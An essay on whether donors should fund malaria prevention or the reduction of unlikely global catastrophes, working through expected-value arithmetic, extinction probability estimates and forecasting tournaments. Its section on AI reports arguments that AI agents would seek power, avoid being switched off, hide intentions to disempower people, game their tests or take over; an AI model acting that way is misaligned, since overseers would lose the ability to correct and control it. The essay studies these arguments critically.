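# Preventing unlikely global catastrophes or solving near-certain problems: the expected-value argument

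## The choice and how expected value compares its two sides

A donor with one million dollars who wants to do as much good as possible can choose between two kinds of problem. One is a disease such as malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people every year and can be prevented with cheap, well-tested methods. The other is a catastrophe that could end humanity but will probably not happen in the donor's lifetime, such as the impact of a very large asteroid or the release of an engineered virus. The best-known argument for spending the money on preventing the catastrophe uses expected value, a way of comparing a large good that may never happen with a smaller one that almost certainly will.

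The figures for malaria are fairly solid. The World Health Organization estimates that the disease killed 634,000 people in 2025, including 464,000 children under five (allAfrica, 2026). The charity evaluator GiveWell looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life at about $4,000 with preventive medicine during the malaria season, $5,500 with mosquito nets, $3,500 with vitamin A supplements and $4,500 with cash for parents who bring their infants to be vaccinated. At $4,000 a life, one million dollars saves 250 lives. The good that the best proven near-term programmes do per dollar is the benchmark for catastrophe prevention.

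### The terms of the comparison

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, the philosophers Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3.

A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity survives and recovers. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, and extinction is the main case.

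A near-certain problem is a harm that is happening now and that known methods reliably reduce, such as child deaths from malaria. A programme's total effect is nearly certain, but its effect on any one child is not.

On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, including that of people who exist only because of our choices, so if extinction prevents a trillion happy lives, all the happiness in them counts as lost.

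On the person-affecting view, what matters is the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway, so the absence of future people is not a loss in itself. Greaves and colleagues sum it up as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives".

The word "near-certain" needs care because the malaria figure is also an expected value. GiveWell estimates that protecting one child with seasonal medicine costs about $7, so a million dollars reaches roughly 140,000 children. If that saves 250 lives, it saves about one child in 570. Nearly all the others would have survived without the medicine. But with so many children, the total depends little on luck. If the rate is right and the children's risks are independent, the number of lives saved will almost always fall between 200 and 300.

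The benchmark rate is uncertain, though firmer than the estimates for preventing unlikely catastrophes. GiveWell (2017) warns that its estimates rest on limited data, informed guesses and value judgements, and advises against taking them literally. In 2011, its staff closely examined a published cost-effectiveness figure they had relied on and found errors that had thrown it off by a factor of about 100. They have done their own analyses since.

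### The formula and an invented example

Prevention does more expected good than the near-term benchmark when

**risk reduction × lives that depend on survival > lives the near-term benchmark saves**

In the formula, risk reduction is the absolute amount by which the money lowers the probability of catastrophe. Halving a risk of one in a million is a relative reduction of 50% but an absolute reduction of only one in two million. The lives that depend on survival are those of everyone alive now plus everyone who will live later if humanity does not die out.

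Suppose, for illustration, that one million dollars lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, that saves 0.8 of a life in expectation. Malaria medicine would save 250 lives for the same money, so it is clearly the better choice. The two options have equal expected value when 2.5 trillion lives (250 × 10 billion) depend on humanity's survival. This is the break-even future population.

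A total of 2.5 trillion future lives is about 300 times the number of people now alive, but reaching it does not require an exotic future. With ten billion people living in each century, it would take 25,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, note that a species that lasts as long as the typical mammal would have more than 200,000 years left, or 20 trillion lives at the same population. The most cautious estimate they use is 100 trillion lives, which excludes space settlement. On that estimate, the hypothetical risk reduction is worth 10,000 lives, forty times the benchmark. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates for a humanity that spreads beyond Earth are larger by many orders of magnitude.

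The choice of benchmark has little effect on this result. Replacing $4,000 with the $5,500 for nets lowers the break-even future population to about 1.8 trillion, and replacing it with the $3,500 for vitamin A raises it to about 2.9 trillion. The risk reduction matters much more, because nobody can measure it and plausible guesses differ by far more than the charities' costs do. If the million dollars reduces the risk by one in a trillion instead of one in ten billion, the break-even future population rises to 250 trillion, and malaria prevention saves more lives in expectation under the cautious estimate of 100 trillion.

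The formula assumes that a future life made possible by survival is worth about as much as the life of a child saved by medicine. Someone who holds the total view can accept this, but someone who holds the person-affecting view cannot. The formula also leaves out the long-run effects of saving children now. Greaves and MacAskill set these effects aside too. They concede that distributing bed nets could turn out to be the best way to improve the far future, but they think this is unlikely.

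The argument is fragile in its remaining assumption, that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. Suppose the donor gives each life 1% less weight for every year that passes before it begins, simply because it comes later. With 100 million new lives a year, all future lives together then count for about as much as ten billion lives today, however long humanity lasts. The invented risk reduction would be worth one life, against 250 for the other option. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount like this defeats their argument, but they reply that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Greaves and colleagues illustrate why with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. It seems clear that you should save the two. Economists are less united. In a survey of discounting specialists that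 Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed with a rate of zero.

### Three probabilities

Arguments about prevention often go wrong because "the probability" can mean the chance that a catastrophe will happen, the chance that a given action will prevent it, or the chance that a vast future will follow if humanity survives. Greaves and colleagues work through an asteroid example with a separate number for each.

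| Probability | Figure in the asteroid example |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe will happen | One in a million that an extinction-level asteroid hits Earth this century |
| The action will prevent it | One in two, for a deflection system costing $20 billion |
| A vast future will follow | One in a thousand that humanity lasts the billion years until Earth becomes uninhabitable |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a risk reduction of one in two million. The last row is used to calculate the other half of the formula, the expected future population. Ten billion people a century for a billion years comes to 100 quadrillion lives, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of that future gives an expected population of 100 trillion. One two-millionth of 100 trillion is 50 million expected lives saved, at $400 each, a tenth of the cost of saving a life with malaria medicine.

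The donor's million would pay for one twenty-thousandth of the system. Its proportional share of the benefit is 2,500 lives in expectation, compared with 250 from malaria medicine. One objection is that a twenty-thousandth of a deflection system deflects nothing. Greaves and MacAskill answer the general form of this objection by noting that organisations working on such risks take donations of every size and expand in response, and that the first dollars in a field usually do more good than later ones. That answer is reasonable for a research group or a sky survey, but for a single large machine it holds only if other people are likely to pay for the rest.

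Some common remarks confuse the three probabilities. "It will probably never happen" concerns only the chance of the catastrophe. In the asteroid example, the remark has a 999,999 in a million chance of being true, yet prevention still has the higher expected value. The opposite mistake is to conclude that because a catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance of happening, money spent against it has a good chance of making a difference. A million dollars might lower that chance by only one in a billion, so the gift would almost certainly not affect whether humanity survives. Averting a catastrophe this century also doesn't guarantee the billion years, since another may follow in the next.

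For the full $20 billion, there is about a one-in-two-billion chance that the asteroid is on its way, the system stops it and humanity then lasts a billion years. Some philosophers doubt that such small chances should guide anyone's choice, however large the benefit.

### Why "hedging" is an imperfect word

The expected-value argument for spending on prevention does not depend on disliking risk, so it is misleading to call that spending hedging or insurance for humanity. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $300, and an insurer with staff to pay will charge more than that, say $400. An owner who cared only about expected money would keep the $400 and take the chance. Most owners buy the policy because they dislike risk: losing the house would hurt them far more than a thousand times as much as losing $300.

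The argument for prevention does not depend on dislike of risk. On this argument, a donor who is indifferent between saving one life for certain and having a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand should choose prevention once the future population passes break-even, because prevention then has the higher expected value. By contrast, people buy insurance because they dislike risk, even though expected value counts against buying it.

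Greaves and MacAskill think that risk aversion would strengthen their case, because prevention makes the worst outcomes less likely. This seems right for donors who worry about how the world turns out. But many donors worry instead that their own gift will achieve nothing, and for them risk aversion favors solving the near-certain problem. In the invented example, the malaria donation almost certainly saves about 250 people, while the prevention donation has a one in ten billion chance of changing whether humanity survives.

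Insurance also pays out after the loss, and extinction would leave nobody to receive the payment. A smoke alarm is a closer comparison than fire insurance because it can help prevent the loss.

### Parfit's comparison and longtermism

The idea that extinction is uniquely bad owes much to a passage at the end of *Reasons and Persons*, where the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. All agree that each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought most people would say that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

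Parfit based his claim on what the survivors of a war that kills 99% of people could go on to do. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so a war that kills everyone also prevents nearly all of the history that people might have had. If only deaths counted, he would be wrong by a wide margin, because in a world of eight billion the first war kills 7.92 billion people and killing everyone adds 80 million more.

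He expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would mourn the lost future happiness. Others, who see little value in that sum but a great deal in science, art and progress towards a just world, would mourn the lost future achievements. The second group matters for the donor's choice because it shows that someone can think extinction uniquely bad without holding the total view. Such people have no obvious way to weigh the loss of future science against the lives of 250 children, and the formula does not provide one because it counts lives.

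The comparison also depends on the survivors recovering. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a critique of the case for prevention, the philosopher David Thorstad retells it and adds that people could rebuild civilisation after the lesser war and probably would. If the remaining 80 million never did, that war would also be an existential catastrophe, and most of the gap between the two wars would close. Parfit's judgement concerns how bad extinction would be, but to decide where to give, the donor also needs to know how much a million dollars does to prevent it.

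Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our choices. Greaves and MacAskill, who defend the strong version, count the far future as starting about a hundred years from now. Both views differ from a preference for preventing extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that even a strong longtermist will find many other ways of improving the future that rival preventing extinction in expected value. And a donor with no interest in the far future could still choose prevention if a million dollars lowered the risk to people now alive by enough to save more than 250 of them in expectation. With eight billion people at stake, that would take a risk reduction of about one in 32 million.

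## How likely the catastrophes are

A donor can't lower the risk of a catastrophe by more than the chance that it will happen. Defences against an extinction-level asteroid could reduce the risk by at most one in a million. If advanced AI has a one-in-ten chance of ruining humanity's future, the maximum reduction is 100,000 times larger. Serious writers have published both figures, but the evidence for them is very different. Estimates for natural threats can draw on a long record, while estimates for threats that people have created rest mostly on argument and opinion.

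### What humanity's survival so far shows

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be surprising if natural events had a high chance of wiping it out in any given year. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this fact to estimate a limit on the natural extinction rate in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). A species therefore has about a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years at a rate of one in 87,000 a year, and about a one-in-a-million chance at one in 14,000. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the same 10% threshold gives a limit of one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 a century.

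These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The method has the advantage of covering every natural threat at once, including those nobody has thought of. But a 10% test is lenient, because one species in ten would survive 200,000 years even at the rate it excludes.

A more troubling objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can do this calculation. If science takes 200,000 years to develop, anyone who does the calculation will find that their species has survived for 200,000 years, however dangerous those years were.

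Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in four ways. In the simplest model, the ability to do science arrives in a single chance step that is equally likely every year. Even if that step is extremely unlikely in any given year, the limits loosen by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely, the few lineages that reached science would have had to reach it early, so they would have a shorter history than humans do. The limits fail only if science takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, with almost no chance of arriving early.

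The paper calls that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour spread through Europe. Art is much less direct evidence than dated fossils, so this is only suggestive. The fossil record of other species is better evidence, because their extinctions have little bearing on whether humans exist to count them. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a one-in-560,000 chance a year for each species. That is well within the limits drawn from 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, except for the strictest, which it slightly exceeds.

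None of this applies to dangers that earlier humans did not face. Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, which by the same 10% test rules out only annual extinction risks above about 3%. Modern life may also make old dangers worse. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the field, cites a warning that the limits ignore how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems people now depend on.

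### Models of particular threats

For a danger without a long record, researchers usually multiply the chance that an event will happen by the chance that it would kill everyone if it did. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply this method to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If a nuclear war has a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the risk that year was at least one in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes.

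The one-in-a-thousand chance in that calculation is an assumption, though history offers some guidance. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. They describe a dispute among climate modellers about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, while another expects much less soot and milder effects.

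Forecasters who studied the historical record of pandemics mostly put the annual chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35%, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. They could use that figure as a starting point and then debate how far vaccines lower it and air travel raises it. The record provides no such starting point for extinction, because no disease has come close to killing everyone.

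*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, uses several models to estimate the probability of human extinction from biotechnology this century. The estimates range from about 1.6 in a million to 2 in 100, a 12,500-fold difference. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider such an extinction extremely unlikely but possible, which describes the bottom of the range much better than the top.

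### What experts have guessed

The best-known figures for total risk are personal judgements, and they concern different outcomes. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than a 50% chance of surviving the century, though people could live through its collapse and perhaps recover. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median estimate among experts on global catastrophes was a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, at one in six over the next century.

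Later writers often blur these differences. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for instance, cites Ord's one in six as a probability of extinction by 2100. That changes both the outcome and the date, and it overstates how likely he thinks extinction is.

Periods differ too, so it helps to convert each figure to an annual rate. If the risk is the same every year, humanity survives the century only by surviving each of its hundred years, which gives for Ord's estimate

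**annual risk = 1 − (1 − 1/6)^(1/100) ≈ 0.0018, or about 1 in 550**

Dividing Ord's one-in-six risk for the century by 100 gives an annual risk of one in 600. This shortcut is accurate enough for small risks but becomes less accurate as the risk grows. The annual risk is also unlikely to be constant, because most of Ord's total comes from technologies still under development. The annual figure is therefore useful for comparing estimates, but it is a poor guide to the risk in any particular year.

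Expert judgement can take in considerations that no dataset covers, though its great weakness is the lack of feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but nobody has been able to check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome. Ord says he means his numbers to show the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to regard them as partly guesswork, and note that David Thorstad has criticised Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high.

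### The forecasting tournament

The most ambitious attempt to improve on such guesses is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over short periods. According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions within their own group, then in teams that mixed experts and superforecasters, and finally read what other teams had written. They could revise their forecasts after each stage.

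The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The second method gives participants a reason to think carefully, but those who share a mistake can score well by predicting that others will make it.

A catastrophe, in the tournament's terms, kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for 2100:

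| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The sample of experts was not neutral, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement takes a strong interest in existential risk. In a post on biological risks by Bridget Williams and the institute, the extinction estimate from experts in that field comes from just seven people.

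The wording of a question can affect the answers even more than who is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and wording probably affects them less, but nobody has shown how much less.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over months of discussion, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. Some participants blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments and could wait more than a week for a reply.

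A smaller project in 2023 tested that explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls among 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic at 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

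Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. No forecast that comes due by 2030 would do much to settle the disagreement, and one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

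The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. People who made better short-range forecasts did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

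The superforecasters' errors about AI benchmarks are therefore not a good reason to dismiss their 1%, but their own answers suggest that they should revise it. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AI able to replace human labour in general arrives by 2070. Evidence that such AI is coming sooner than they expected should move their estimate towards the higher figure, which is still low by the experts' standards.

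### Recent views on AI

AI accounts for most of the risk in Ord's total, and the tournament's two groups differed more on it, in percentage points, than on any other danger. Opinion has also been changing faster on AI than on the other dangers.

The largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, collected estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used nearly the same question before an event on AI risk at Harvard University and found a mean of 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be unusually worried about AI, so this result is weak evidence of wider opinion. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction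 by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)*.

Individual experts' estimates range from near zero to near certainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The survey also finds that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, which is a reason to treat expertise in AI and expertise in AI risk as different qualifications. But the people who have studied the risk are not necessarily right, since many took up the subject because they were already worried.

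In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, used his opening lecture in Toronto to warn of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). This is one of the most alarming forecasts so far from someone with his experience. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and that nobody, including an American president, could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. He put the risk of a takeover in the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

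That figure is about 55 times the annual rate implied by Ord's one in six. The two forecasts cover different events, because some people could survive a takeover, though a permanent one would almost certainly count as an existential catastrophe. The figure is also one person's judgement, but unlike most estimates in this field, it covers a period short enough for people to check. One year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against a 10% forecast, but several such years would be stronger evidence.

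Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes an argument behind such fears, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in steps. The first four are that people will be able to build powerful AI agents, that they will have strong incentives to do so, that agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents that have the wrong goals but still look attractive to use, and that some of the latter will seek power over people. In 2021 Carlsmith gave these steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, each assuming the ones before it, for a combined 13.5%. The remaining steps, in which such agents gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently, brought his total to about 5% by 2070.

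Thorstad disputes the claim that AI agents with almost any goal would seek power because power is useful for almost anything. He accepts that power is useful but denies that agents will therefore pursue it regardless of the consequences. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion holds only if AI agents care so little about humanity that they would permanently disempower it to gain power.

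Some researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) showed mathematically that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the situations an agent can reach, the best plan keeps the agent's options open. Being switched off closes every option, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad replies by imagining that the "off" state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would now choose to count sheep. If that seems too easy a way to stop agents from seeking power, then counting possible rewards is a poor guide to what real systems will do.

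This is a good objection to using the theorem as evidence of danger. Thorstad is less convincing on what training will produce. He acknowledges that some AI systems have learned the wrong goal, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. But he says these are mostly simple systems, and that language models understand morality far better. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused. The refusal shows that a model can give the right answer, but it doesn't show that a more capable agent would act on it. Thorstad himself notes that a system intending to disempower people would have little reason to tell them.

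Christiano expects the opposite trend. The interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that better grading and fixes for models that game their tests will help for the next few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The disagreement is partly about whether good behaviour in today's systems will last as they become more capable. Thorstad's paper gives reasons to lower the probabilities of two of Carlsmith's steps, but not to set either at zero. Cutting each to a tenth would reduce the 5% to 0.05%.

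### Whether "low-probability" is the right description

With every estimate converted to a constant annual rate, the spread is easy to see:

| Source and outcome | Stated probability | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues: extinction from natural causes | Probably below 1 in 870,000 a year | Below 1 in 870,000 |
| Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 1% | 1 in 7,800 |
| Tournament experts: extinction by 2100 | 6% | 1 in 1,300 |
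| Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 6 | 1 in 550 |
| 2008 conference: extinction by 2100 | 19% | 1 in 440 |
| Rees: collapse of civilisation by 2100 | 50% | 1 in 140 |
| Christiano: AI takeover within a year | 10% | 1 in 10 |

"Low-probability" clearly fits the top row but fits the bottom row badly, since few people would call a one-in-ten chance of losing control of the world within a year remote. A higher risk could make prevention more or less valuable, because it also shortens the time humanity can expect to last.

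The amount of disagreement depends on the threat:

| Threat | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Tournament experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Pandemics | 3.3% (engineered only) | 1% | 0.012% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Who is most pessimistic depends on the catastrophe. Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree on the risk of nuclear war, and the tournament's experts give the highest estimate. For pandemics, Ord's estimate is more than 270 times the superforecasters', and his broader definition of the outcome probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

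Someone who is unsure which estimate to believe still needs a probability for the expected-value formula, and usually gets one by weighting each estimate by how likely it seems to be right. Suppose a donor is 90% confident in the AI sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and 10% confident in the worried group's 20%. The weighted average is 2.1%, nearly eighteen times the figure the donor thinks is probably right, and almost all of it comes from the view the donor mostly rejects. Doubt about the high estimates therefore lowers the average much less than people might expect. The result also depends heavily on whether the donor's 10% should have been 1%, and neither the historical record nor the forecasting tournament can settle that.

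## How much a given sum changes the odds

Nobody can observe a tiny change in the chance of human extinction, so every figure for what a donation achieves comes from a calculation. Most of these calculations have the same form:

**risk reduction per dollar = chance of catastrophe × share of that chance a programme removes ÷ cost of the programme**

Budgets give a fair idea of what a programme costs. The share of the risk it would remove is usually the least reliable estimate, because it requires a guess about how well the programme would work against an event that has never happened.

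### Asteroids, pandemics and AI

Greaves and MacAskill make this calculation for three threats. In each case they work out how many lives $100 saves in expectation and compare the answer with bednets, which at $4,000 a life save 0.025 lives per $100. Their main estimate of the expected future population is 10^24, which gives some weight to the possibility that humanity spreads through space. They repeat each calculation with a low estimate of 10^18 and with a cautious 10^14, or 100 trillion, which excludes that possibility.

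The best data are on asteroids. NASA began the Spaceguard Survey in 1996. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had tracked more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre across, including all those of at least ten kilometres across 99% of the sky. Following Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill assume that a ten-kilometre asteroid would have a 1% chance of causing extinction if it hit, and that advance warning would let people reduce that chance by a twentieth through deflection, shelters and stored food. On these assumptions, every $100 spent on the survey saved an expected 500 million lives on the main estimate, 500 on the low one and 0.05 on the cautious one, which is still twice as many as $100 spent on bednets saves.

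But NASA has already spent that money, and a donor today can fund only the remaining search. The chance of a ten-kilometre impact in the next hundred years is now about one in 150 million, and finding the remaining asteroids of that size would cost up to $1.2 billion. Multiplying one in 150 million by 1% and then by a twentieth gives a risk reduction of one in 300 billion for the full $1.2 billion. Each $100 saves about 300,000 lives on the main estimate, 0.3 on the low one and 0.00003 on the cautious one. On the cautious estimate, $100 spent on bednets saves about 900 times as many lives.

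On the same cautious estimate, a donor's million dollars saves 2,500 lives in the asteroid example that Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley use elsewhere, but about 0.3 in the calculation here. The example is based on the assumptions that every impact would wipe out humanity and that a deflection system would have an even chance of working. The two figures differ by a factor of about 9,000, although two of the three philosophers worked on both, in the same year and about the same threat.

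For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill start from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of the extinction risk this century. They drop the highest, whose method Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves consider flawed, and take the geometric mean of the other two, or one in 22,000. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which gives the higher number less influence than an ordinary average does. Expected-value reasoning normally calls for the ordinary average, which would be higher, so their choice works against their own conclusion.

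They also adopt Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate, based on World Bank figures, that spending $250 billion on stronger health systems would reduce this risk of one in 22,000 by at least 1%, or one in 2.2 million. On the main estimate of the future population, that comes to about 200 million lives saved per $100, compared with 0.025 for bednets. The low estimate gives 200 lives per $100, and the cautious one gives 0.02, slightly fewer than bednets.

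The break-even future population follows from the same inputs. At $4,000 a life, $250 billion spent on bednets saves 62.5 million people. A one-in-2.2-million reduction in extinction risk matches that when

**62.5 million × 2.2 million ≈ 1.4 × 10^14 lives**

depend on humanity's survival. That is 140 trillion, somewhat above the cautious estimate. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the reduction in extinction risk saves about 3,600 lives in expectation, and bednets save 17,000 times as many.

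The figure of 3,600 undervalues health systems because it leaves out the people whom better hospitals and laboratories would save from ordinary diseases and smaller epidemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly note in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that much of the money spent against extinction would also help with lesser dangers. The $250 billion is also at the top of the range of expected costs, and it pays for a very broad programme that was not designed to prevent extinction.

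The bednet figure is also generous because it assumes, as Greaves and MacAskill do, that the benefits grow in proportion to the money. That assumption is harmless for a donor with $1 million, but nobody could soon spend $250 billion on bednets at $4,000 per life saved. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so saving 62.5 million would mean preventing every malaria death for about a century.

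Their $4,000 per life was GiveWell's 2020 figure for nets. At GiveWell's current figure of $5,500, the break-even future population for the pandemic programme falls to 100 trillion, equal to the cautious estimate. If seasonal medicine is the benchmark instead, it stays at 140 trillion. Over nineteen years, GiveWell has directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention and expects it to save more than 235,000 lives, a similar price of roughly $4,300 per life.

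AI has the least data of the three. Greaves and MacAskill say experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, and they use 0.1% to be conservative. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Together, these figures imply that each billion dollars reduces the risk by one in 100,000. Each $100 is then worth a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low one and 100 on the cautious one. The cautious figure is 4,000 times what bednets achieve with the same money.

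Of the three things a donor could still fund, only AI work beats bednets on the cautious estimate. Per dollar, it lowers risk about 5,500 times as much as the pandemic programme does. A factor of 22 comes from the higher chance of an AI catastrophe, and the remaining factor of 250 comes from assuming that $1 billion cuts AI risk by the same proportion as $250 billion cuts pandemic risk.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard evidence for the AI figure. They point to how little was being spent, with only one major foundation focusing on such work and spending less than $30 million a year. That makes a high return plausible, but an estimate made when a field has little funding needs revising as funding grows. Greaves and MacAskill call neglect crucial to their argument, and they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already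 went to the most valuable work of this kind.

### Other estimates of what a million dollars does

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney estimates how much one million dollars would raise humanity's chance of survival, keeping the figure deliberately low to avoid favouring prevention. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on its own survival for the next thousand years, its chance of surviving those years would rise by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would provide 10^13 hours a year, or 10^16 hours in all. One million dollars hires ten people for a year, who work 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of that total. Two trillionths of one percentage point is 2 × 10^-14, or one in 50 trillion.

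Tarsney thinks the true figure is probably much higher. The first hours spent on a problem usually achieve more than the last, and work done now can help in any of the next thousand years, while work done 500 years from now comes too late for half of them. He says he could justify raising the figure by several orders of magnitude. The method is useful as a cautious starting point, but it uses no information about what the ten people would do during the year.

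*The case for reducing existential risks*, Benjamin Todd's article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is at the other extreme. Todd finds it plausible that $100 billion would lower existential risk by more than one percentage point over the next century. If the effect is proportional to the money, one million dollars lowers the risk by at least 10^-7, or one in ten million. He calls this "more of an informed guess" and says that GiveWell's estimates for malaria are far more solid.

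In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Greg Lewis imagines spending the same $100 billion at $1 billion a year for a century, and assumes it would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%, a hundredth of the effect Todd expects. Todd replies that the risk is several times higher than 1%, and that the next billion dollars would reduce it by more than Lewis assumes if the money went to the most neglected work. Both estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, and no one would be able to show it.

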